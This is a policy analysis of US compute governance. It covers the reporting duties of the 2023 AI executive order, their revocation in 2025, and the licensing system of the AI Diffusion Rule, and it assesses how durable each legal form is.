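# The Repeal of US Compute Reporting and the AI Diffusion Rule as Tests of Durability

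## Compute governance, its legal forms and the case for it as insurance

Compute governance means using laws, reports, licences and technical systems to monitor or steer the use of large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. In the United States, the Biden administration introduced two such measures, and the Trump administration has ended both. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order that made AI developers report large training runs and computing clusters (many AI chips networked to work on one task). In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that it had issued that January, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule.

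New governments often drop their predecessors' policies, but these two cases matter more widely because they bear on an argument for compute governance. The argument is that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so governments should keep the means of controlling it ready as a kind of insurance. Insurance only helps if it is in force when the loss comes, and the executive order lasted less than fifteen months.

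### Why governments reach for chips

AI systems are built from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and a chip running one user's calculation can't run another's at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases what has become the usual case for governing AI through its hardware on this difference.

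They argue that compute has four properties that make it useful for governance. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of power. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies supply it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors.

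Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating training rather than waiting to regulate what people do with finished models. Training requires a conspicuous building, while a finished model runs on modest hardware and can be stolen, after which its copies are very hard to find.

A government that can locate and count compute gains three capacities in their scheme. Visibility means knowing who is building what, through reports from developers and cloud companies, a chip registry, or monitoring of chip workloads. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising public supercomputers. Enforcement means ensuring that rules are followed, by cutting off a violator's access to compute, limiting how many chips can work together, or requiring several parties to consent before a large run starts. The 2023 order dealt almost entirely with visibility, and the Diffusion Rule mainly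 with allocation. Enforcement depends on visibility because a regulator can't punish a breach it doesn't know about.

Later work has mostly found compute a weaker point of control than this suggests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the thresholds in US and EU law rest on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Counters built into the chips could provide one, but Ansari estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. The concentration of suppliers that makes such a scheme possible may not last that long. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that if algorithms keep improving at the present pace, developers may reach dangerous capabilities on hardware that falls below any limit.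 These findings suggest that compute controls can still work but are most effective now and weaken each year, so a gap of a year or two in using them does more harm than it would for rules that stay equally effective over time.

### FLOP and TPP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Rules on compute measure the total work in a training run in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold (a total above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer) at 10^25 FLOP. The reporting rule that the United States proposed in 2024 used thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP per second for computing clusters, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

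Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, gives a sense of these numbers. According to Nvidia, 256 H100s together reach 10^18 operations a second, using 8-bit numbers and sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the nominal speed. Dividing by 256, then halving once to remove the shortcut and again for the 16-bit numbers common in training, gives just under 10^15 operations a second for one H100. A 10^20 cluster would therefore need about 100,000 of them. At full speed, that cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate, it would take about a month.

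Total processing performance (TPP) measures a single chip and belongs to export control. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains it as speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, without sparsity. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, against a limit of 4,800 in the China rules that the article describes. (The article's own figure for the H100, 7,912, is half the right one, because it halves a speed that already excludes sparsity.)

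### How hard each legal form is to undo

American rules on compute have taken several legal forms, and the form determines who can end them. This ranking lists them from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Form | Who can end it | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order |
| One-off survey | The agency | Send no further survey |
| Proposed rule | The agency | Withdraw it, or never finish it |
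| Interim final rule (takes effect before the agency has considered public comments) | The agency, Congress or a court | Normally a new rule with public comment; courts can also strike it down for skipping comment without good cause |
| Final rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Publish a proposal, answer the comments, publish the new rule, wait 30 days, defend it in court |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | Pass a repeal and get it signed, or override a veto; or let an expiry date go by |

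The executive order, the survey and the proposed rule are almost equally easy to undo, because a single decision within the executive branch can end any of them. A president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately and without consulting anyone, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (CRS, 2024) gives the example of a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell workers they need not join a union. New presidents reversed that policy in 1993, 2001 and 2009. Compute reporting never moved beyond these three forms, the least durable ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, ran a pilot survey in January 2024, and Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*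 describes the rule proposed that September as its follow-up. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it.

Final rules are meant to be harder to undo. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an agency repealing a rule must normally follow the same public procedure it used to make the rule, give good reasons, and address the "serious reliance interests" of people who arranged their affairs around it. Courts generally require the same procedure for suspending a published rule. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a shortcut, allowing it to void a rule by joint resolution. The agency may then not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

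Agencies have recently become less strict about seeking public comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a count in which about 31% of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no public comment procedure. A court may later strike down such a rule, but it has effects until then. Calling a rule "interim" also doesn't mean it will be short-lived. Another study they cite found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s.

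Interim and final rules on chip exports hardly differ in how easily they can be repealed. Congress exempted export control from the public-comment and court-review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that ordinarily provides these protections. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* instead requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain the change. BIS can therefore repeal either kind of rule without inviting comments and with little risk of the usual lawsuits. The Diffusion Rule, formally an interim final rule, was in practice only slightly more durable than an executive order.

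Even statutes can lapse without a vote to repeal them. The legal basis for the compute reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require companies to report on industry relevant to defence. All but four of the act's provisions expire unless Congress extends them, and the power to survey industry is one of those that expire. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not extend them until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a later report from the same service, gives the next expiry date as September 30, 2026, and describes a bill that would extend the act for five more years.

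### The insurance argument

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The insurance argument begins from ignorance about it:

1. Nobody knows how hard alignment is.
2. If alignment is hard, compute governance averts large losses.
3. If alignment is easy, compute governance costs little.
4. Compute governance will be in force when governments need it.

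So governments should build it now, before they know whether alignment is hard. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard, L the loss that working compute governance would then avert, s the probability that it is still working at that point, and C the cost of maintaining it. The insurance is worth buying if p × s × L is greater than C. Most of the dispute concerns p, L and C, but the two reversals are evidence about s.

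Winter and Bullock (2026) make the closest published argument to this one in *Radical Optionality*, though they consider uncertainty about more than alignment. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that a technology with AI's military uses will need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide this oversight takes years to build. The last assumption rules out waiting. From these assumptions, they argue for gathering information and building expertise now, while holding off on bans and licences.

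Winter and Bullock make a strong case that the burden is small, at least for reporting. They say the proposed BIS rule would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. But this lighter measure also prevents less harm by itself, because somebody has to act on the reports. The measures that could halt a dangerous run directly, such as the hardware limits, offline licences and global registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would burden far more people. They may also entrench whoever controls them, since *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that control tends to become concentrated when a resource is so easy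 to meter and deny. Winter and Bullock would start with gathering information and add stronger powers once the need is clear, which seems a fair answer provided the information is still being collected by then.

None of their four assumptions concerns whether the capacity, once built, will survive a change of government. They do say that regulatory regimes tend to be stickier than people expect, but only as a warning against restricting too early. That remark is in tension with their report, a few pages later, that the federal reporting effort came to nothing after Trump revoked the order.

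### Three senses of "in force"

A measure is legally durable if it stays on the books, and operationally durable if staff still apply it and companies still obey it. A measure can be legally durable without being operationally durable. In 1943 President Roosevelt issued an order that provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service, but Richards lists a dozen spending laws between 1997 and 2009 in which Congress forbade the government to spend money on establishing one, so the order existed without the unit. A non-enforcement policy, in which an agency announces that it will not apply a rule that remains law, has the same effect.

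A measure can also keep operating after its legal authority lapses. When the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025, agencies could not award new contracts that used the Act to put their orders ahead of other customers'. But according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, they could arguably keep placing priority orders under certain contracts they had already awarded.

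Functional durability means that a measure's purpose is still served, whether by the original measure or by a successor. A rule can lose this kind of durability even while officials apply it faithfully. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, a state-of-the-art system. Had the bill become law, it could have missed the kind of model it was meant to cover, even if every company had complied.

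A function can also continue after the measure that served it ends. Winter and Bullock think state laws that make developers publish their safety policies are a decent substitute for a federal transparency law, though not for confidential reports to a federal agency. When a successor does appear, what matters is the replacement time, the interval between the end of one measure and the start of another that does the same job. If the measures are meant as insurance against a technology that changes month by month, a long enough interval amounts to having had no insurance.

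## The 2023 order's compute reports and their revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence on October 30, 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to make private companies report on the largest models and computing clusters. Commerce had only conducted one survey and proposed one rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The main loss was therefore a reporting system that had never started.

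### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to two groups, one of which was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

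These companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance for such tests, companies were to include any results on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

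The other group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals and universities. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order left Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to require reports, and set interim thresholds. In September 2024 BIS, the department's export-control bureau, proposed its own thresholds in the Federal Register (2024).

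| Trigger | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training run mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Network inside cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
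| Location of cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

The cluster threshold covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster at the threshold, about 100,000 H100s, reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% of peak speed. With 25,000 H100s, the same run would take about 116 days. The owner of that smaller cluster would not have to report it, although the developer would still have to report the model. The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was much lower, and a thousand H100s would pass it in about three days.

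The order left these thresholds ambiguous because it specified neither the length of the numbers in the calculation nor whether to count sparsity. At Nvidia's highest rate for the H100, which assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity, about 25,600 chips reach 10^20. BIS's proposal to exclude sparsity would have doubled that to about 51,000, and counting at 16 bits would have doubled it again to about 102,000. The proposal's phrase "for AI training" suggests 16 bits, the usual choice for training at the time, but BIS did not say so. An owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

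### A power borrowed from defence law

Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to collect this information rather than asking Congress for a new power. The act allows the president to demand information and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as the president thinks necessary to administer it. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 delegated it to Commerce in 2012, and Commerce delegated it to BIS. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000. That fine by itself would hardly deter a company able to afford a 10^26 training run.

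BIS argued in its 2024 proposal that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and security software already use AI, and that foreign governments are building advanced models into their own forces. It said the United States therefore needs to know which companies can make such models and whether to encourage the development of more. The government also needs to know how the models behave in tests, because an unreliable model in a weapon can kill people, and how well companies protect them, because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model the military depends on. BIS asked about biological weapons and self-replication because it said the government must also prepare the defence industry for enemies who use such models.

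Critics thought this a misuse of the act. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the act was meant to secure supplies in wartime. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a hostile account, reports that Raimondo replied by pointing to other uses, such as semiconductors. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also objected to basing AI reporting on a Cold War defence law.

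The wartime objection is weak for surveys, because the survey power is not limited to war and Commerce uses it routinely. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, testified for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, that between 2018 and 2024 the department completed or began industry assessments in areas including weapon systems and microelectronics.

The AI reports were unusual in their content and duration. Counting the companies that can build a large model is an ordinary industrial survey, but finding out whether a model can copy itself is closer to safety regulation, and BIS could connect it to the defence industry only indirectly, as preparation for enemies. As Skadden (2024) pointed out, the proposal would also have added continuing, periodic reports to regulations written for industry surveys. The act leaves the president wide discretion, so a court might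 well have accepted both extensions, but the order was revoked before any court had to decide.

A member of the U.S. House of Representatives made a broader complaint when she opened a hearing on the order. She argued that Congress had not authorised the government to regulate AI differently from other technologies, yet the order forced developers to tell the government if they were even considering a new system. That overstates the duty, which applied only to very large models and clusters. The order's reporting provisions also gave no one the power to stop a training run or block a release. But Congress never voted on whether AI companies should report to the government, so the reports had no congressional mandate to protect them when the presidency changed hands.

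### One survey and an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, the 88th day. The same day, Raimondo said at the Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to require such reports, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS publicized the survey so little that, in September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) was still inferring that an earlier White House statement about mandatory reports referred to it.

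The survey produced some information. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

The number of companies that answered the survey is not public. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, and the 2024 proposal contains no count of them. The nearest figure is BIS's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, but those are not necessarily the companies it surveyed. BIS also believed that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the red-team results it received were probably from models below the threshold. The survey's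 main value would therefore have been in companies' disclosures about their plans and hardware.

A survey of this kind only reaches companies the agency already knows about. The rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 would have put the burden of coming forward on the companies themselves, in several steps:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, anyone above the thresholds would email BIS to say so, and would include any qualifying run or cluster planned for the next six months.
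2. BIS would reply with questions on training, security, ownership of weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven.
4. A company with nothing new above the thresholds would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

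The six-month look ahead mattered because a company with a threshold-sized cluster could start and finish a 29-day training run between two reporting dates. If the company reported only past activity, the government would learn of the model only after it had been trained. With six months' notice, officials could ask about security and testing before the run began, though the rule gave them no power to delay it.

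The scheme still depended on companies telling the truth. The Defense Production Act would have allowed BIS to inspect premises, but the proposal did not provide for inspections. Some supporters of the rule asked for independent checks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wanted a registry of large collections of chips in the United States and a confidential channel for employees to report dangers that their employer had missed or hidden. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also recommended that BIS accept voluntary reports from employees and outsiders. A registry would have been more useful than such reports for finding unreported training, because a company can much more easily leave a planned run out of an email than hide 100,000 chips from the people who sell and install them.

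Opponents worried about the burden, which the rule's defenders have sometimes understated. Winter and Bullock describe reporting as one email every few months, but that covers only the first step. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies new to them. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight working weeks for one employee. If only five companies qualified, each would spend 1,000 hours, or half of one employee's year. Either amount is much more work than an email, but very little for companies that buy tens of thousands of chips.

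The confidentiality objection is more serious. The member who opened the House hearing complained that developers would regularly have to hand over highly sensitive proprietary data. BIS answered that the Defense Production Act already forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. That protects companies against disclosure by the government but not against hackers, and a file describing how each leading laboratory guards its weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In its proposal, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, so it evidently had not yet settled the question.

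### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The reporting requirements described so far applied to Americans and to people or organisations in the United States. A developer abroad could have rented American chips over the internet without having to file a report. The chips' owner would have reported the cluster, but the order did not require owners to name their customers in that report.

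Sections 4.2(c) and (d) addressed this gap through a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, tied the new duties to an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. American companies that rent out computing power would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, and identify the customer. Foreign firms reselling American services would have to pass on the same information, and an American provider would have to cut off any reseller that refused. Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

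The interim trigger was narrower than the one for domestic reports. A foreign customer's training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A customer could have completed a run that large in four months on a slower cluster of 25,000 H100s without appearing in any report.

Commerce published a draft rule in early 2024, as Mobile World Live reported. The department had not finished it when Trump revoked the 2023 order, and no final version seems to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to report foreign training runs but left in place Executive Order 13984, on identifying foreign cloud customers, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term. Commerce could therefore still complete the customer identification half of the draft without a new instruction from the president.

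### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden's orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

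The order lasted 448 days. BIS took 317 of them to publish its proposed rule. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before the inauguration, and BIS never issued a final rule. No company ever owed a quarterly report. The earliest that one could plausibly have been due was January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation.

What the government had in hand was the answers to the January 2024 survey. BIS does not appear to have said publicly what it did with them. The duty of confidentiality comes from the statute, so it outlasted the order, and nothing in the revocation required BIS to destroy the answers. But they were ageing quickly. Under the proposed rule, companies would have begun by reporting whatever had changed since the survey, which suggests that BIS had no regular way of getting updates in the meantime. If so, much of its information about companies' plans was a year old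 by the time of the revocation. (Later federal arrangements for learning about frontier models are largely voluntary.)

The statutory power to run such a survey still exists, but Congress has been renewing it for only months at a time. After the lapse in the autumn of 2025, Congress extended the Defense Production Act to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the stopgap spending law containing this extension took effect in early September.

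The act still has support despite these short extensions. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for the bill that would extend it to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. Trump has also used the act, most recently for oil production, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026).

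BIS also continues to run surveys. In November 2026 it announced one with the Pentagon that will go to about 500 manufacturers and cover obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry, according to a government release carried by Newsroom America. The revocation therefore removed the instruction to use mandatory questionnaires on AI, but BIS still has the power to send them and still does so.

A future president could therefore replace the survey in about the 88 days that BIS took to get from Biden's order to a questionnaire, provided that Congress had not let the act lapse and that BIS still had people who knew what to ask. A standing reporting system would take longer, since BIS had not completed one in 448 days under a president who wanted it.

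### Whether a final rule would have outlived the order

If BIS had finalized the rule, it would probably have survived the revocation of Biden's order on paper, at least for some months. The proposal also rested on the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, and both remained in place after the revocation. BIS would have had to repeal the rule separately. It could not have used the exemption that lets it change export controls without public comment, because this rule did not rest on export-control law. BIS would have had to explain publicly why the government no longer needed information that it had recently called essential to national defence.

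However, given the usual 30-day wait, BIS would have had to publish the final rule by about December 21, 2024 for it to be in force when Trump took office. That would have left ten weeks to consider the comments and finish the text. The new Congress could still have voided the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which applied to rules Congress had received since about mid-August 2024. BIS did not publish even the proposal until September, so any final version would have fallen within that period. Because such a vote also blocks similar rules afterwards, a late final rule might have left compute reporting in a worse position than no rule.

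Even if the rule had survived Congress, it would still have depended on BIS acting every quarter. Companies would have had to email BIS short notices of planned training runs and clusters on their own initiative, but they would have owed detailed answers on security, weights and red-team tests only after BIS sent its questions. An administration that disliked the rule could have made it largely ineffective without repealing it, by leaving the emails unanswered. The government would then have learned little beyond what the notices contained.

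The lapse of the Defense Production Act would also have left BIS with doubtful authority to require one quarter's notices, because the quarterly date of October 15, 2025 fell in the weeks when the survey power had expired.

Even a neglected rule would have helped a later administration that wanted the information. With the thresholds, deadlines and definitions already settled, it could have resumed full reporting by answering the next quarter's emails. Without a rule, it can still send another one-off survey fairly quickly, but to get regular reports it would have to resume the rulemaking that BIS left in October 2024, with thresholds written for the chips and models of that time.

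## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finished its reporting rule, but in the last days of the Biden administration it completed a much more ambitious rule on exports. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Exceptions let some buyers skip the licence, and caps limited how much computing power most other buyers could have.

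Earlier chip controls had concentrated on China and other countries of concern. BIS said it was extending them to all other countries because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and because thieves could copy a frontier model from a data centre in any country, including an ally.

### Three groups of countries

The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 (less than a third of an H100's) and some slower chips that are fast for their size. How easily a buyer could get them depended on where its data centre was and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

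Eighteen partners had nearly free access. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer in any of them needed no licence if it signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner group, or to rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the weights control. Exporters had to send BIS the certificate only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

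Macau and the 22 countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict controls, and BIS would normally refuse licences for them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists these countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Every other country fell into a middle group. This included close trading partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025), as well as 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Because of the headquarters test, a Polish company could not avoid this status by building its data centre in Germany. BIS said it had chosen partners whose governments guard against diversion of technology and whose firms would use AI in ways that serve shared interests. It did not explain why, for instance, Spain met that standard and Portugal did not.

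### The caps in H100s

Dividing each cap by the H100's TPP gives almost exactly round numbers, so BIS probably set the caps in H100s and converted them.

| Who the cap applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licences for a middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 100,000 |
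| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The caps limited total computing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 would have counted twice as much toward them. BIS set the operators' caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It therefore had to forecast the growth of frontier clusters through 2027, and it left later years open.

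The small-order exception carried little risk of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. A single buyer with a country's whole allowance of 50,000 would need about 58 days. The national cap alone would not have stopped a middle-group country from training a model of the size covered by the 2023 order, but it would have left the country further behind as frontier training runs grew.

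Even small orders required paperwork. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the buyer had to certify that it was still within its annual limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days. Exporters also had to give notice before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. The annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not increase it by ordering through subsidiaries.

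### Approved operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", whose data centres may receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres a few months earlier, in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The Diffusion Rule divided the status into universal and national versions.

Universal status was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country. One approval covered data centres everywhere except the embargoed countries. The company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 in the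 middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

Middle-group companies could also get national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country and were subject to the caps in the table. Operators' chips did not count against the national cap, which the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed thought was perhaps the most important advantage of national status.

In return, operators had to meet 19 paragraphs of conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Their data centres needed security in line with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server halls could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had intrusion sensors and a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet staff for ties to embargoed governments and stop relying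 on advanced chips and network equipment from companies in those countries.

The rule set more specific conditions for model weights. Operators had to store the weights of a controlled model on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface.

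The rule would also have required operators to file two sets of reports. Each January and July, they would have had to list the chips they had received and, if they had national status, their current customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) section on validated end users. Each February and August, they would have had to account for the chips of their whole corporate group. BIS could have inspected records and sites, and withdrawn validated end user status from operators that broke the conditions.

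### One order from Poland

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and in July 2025 a Polish cloud company had wanted 20,000 H100s for a data centre near Warsaw. The order would have come to about 316 million TPP.

1. The company could not use the partner exception, because Poland was not a partner. The small-order exception would give it 1,700 chips a year, so filling the order that way would take 12 years.
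2. The seller could apply for an ordinary licence, attaching the purchase order. BIS would presume approval, but the order would use 40% of Poland's allowance through 2027. If other Polish buyers had already taken 35,000 chips, BIS would have room to approve only 15,000.
3. The Polish government could negotiate with Washington to raise the national cap, at most doubling it.
4. The company could apply for national operator status. Its own cap would be 80,000 H100s that quarter, so the order would fit easily and leave Poland's allowance untouched. But it would have to meet the security conditions, and could not train a model above the weights threshold in Poland without permission.
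5. An American company with universal status could build the data centre instead, and rent it to the Polish company. It would need no licence, provided that it owned at least 286,000 H100s in all, so that these 20,000 stayed within 7%. It would have to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to the new site.

The rule was unclear about whether national status required a deal between the two governments. The conditions for operators required one, but the section on applications provided only that the United States "may" seek assurances. For a Polish customer in a hurry, renting from one of the largest American companies could easily have been the safest option.

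### Closed model weights

The rule's other new control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters could send these weights without a licence to companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, even if the storage site was in a middle-group country, as long as the site met the security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for anyone else. The control also applied to models that foreign developers had trained abroad on chips covered by American export law. Customers in places not under existing sanctions could still use a controlled model over the internet, because the rule restricted only possession of the weights.

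BIS exempted published weights because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. But the regulation defined this exemption by compute rather than ability. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it takes to match the best open model. If someone published a strong model that had needed little compute, that threshold could stay below 10^26, and the exemption would cover only models that the rule didn't control anyway.

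### What would have served safety

For AI safety, the most useful part of the rule was probably its information on large clusters. The 2023 order had asked owners of clusters in the United States to report them. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have learned where most large shipments abroad went and who owned the chips. The rule would also have recovered some of the domestic information, because the February and August reports covered the operator's data centres in the United States. An American cloud company that took universal status would therefore have had to disclose its domestic chips. A company that built only in the United States could have avoided this by not applying for that status. The rule did not require anyone to report a planned training run or the results of red-team tests.

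The security conditions would have made theft harder, but for model weights they applied mainly to storage abroad and to approved operators. A laboratory that kept its weights in the United States and was not an approved operator would have had no security duties under the rule, however capable its model was.

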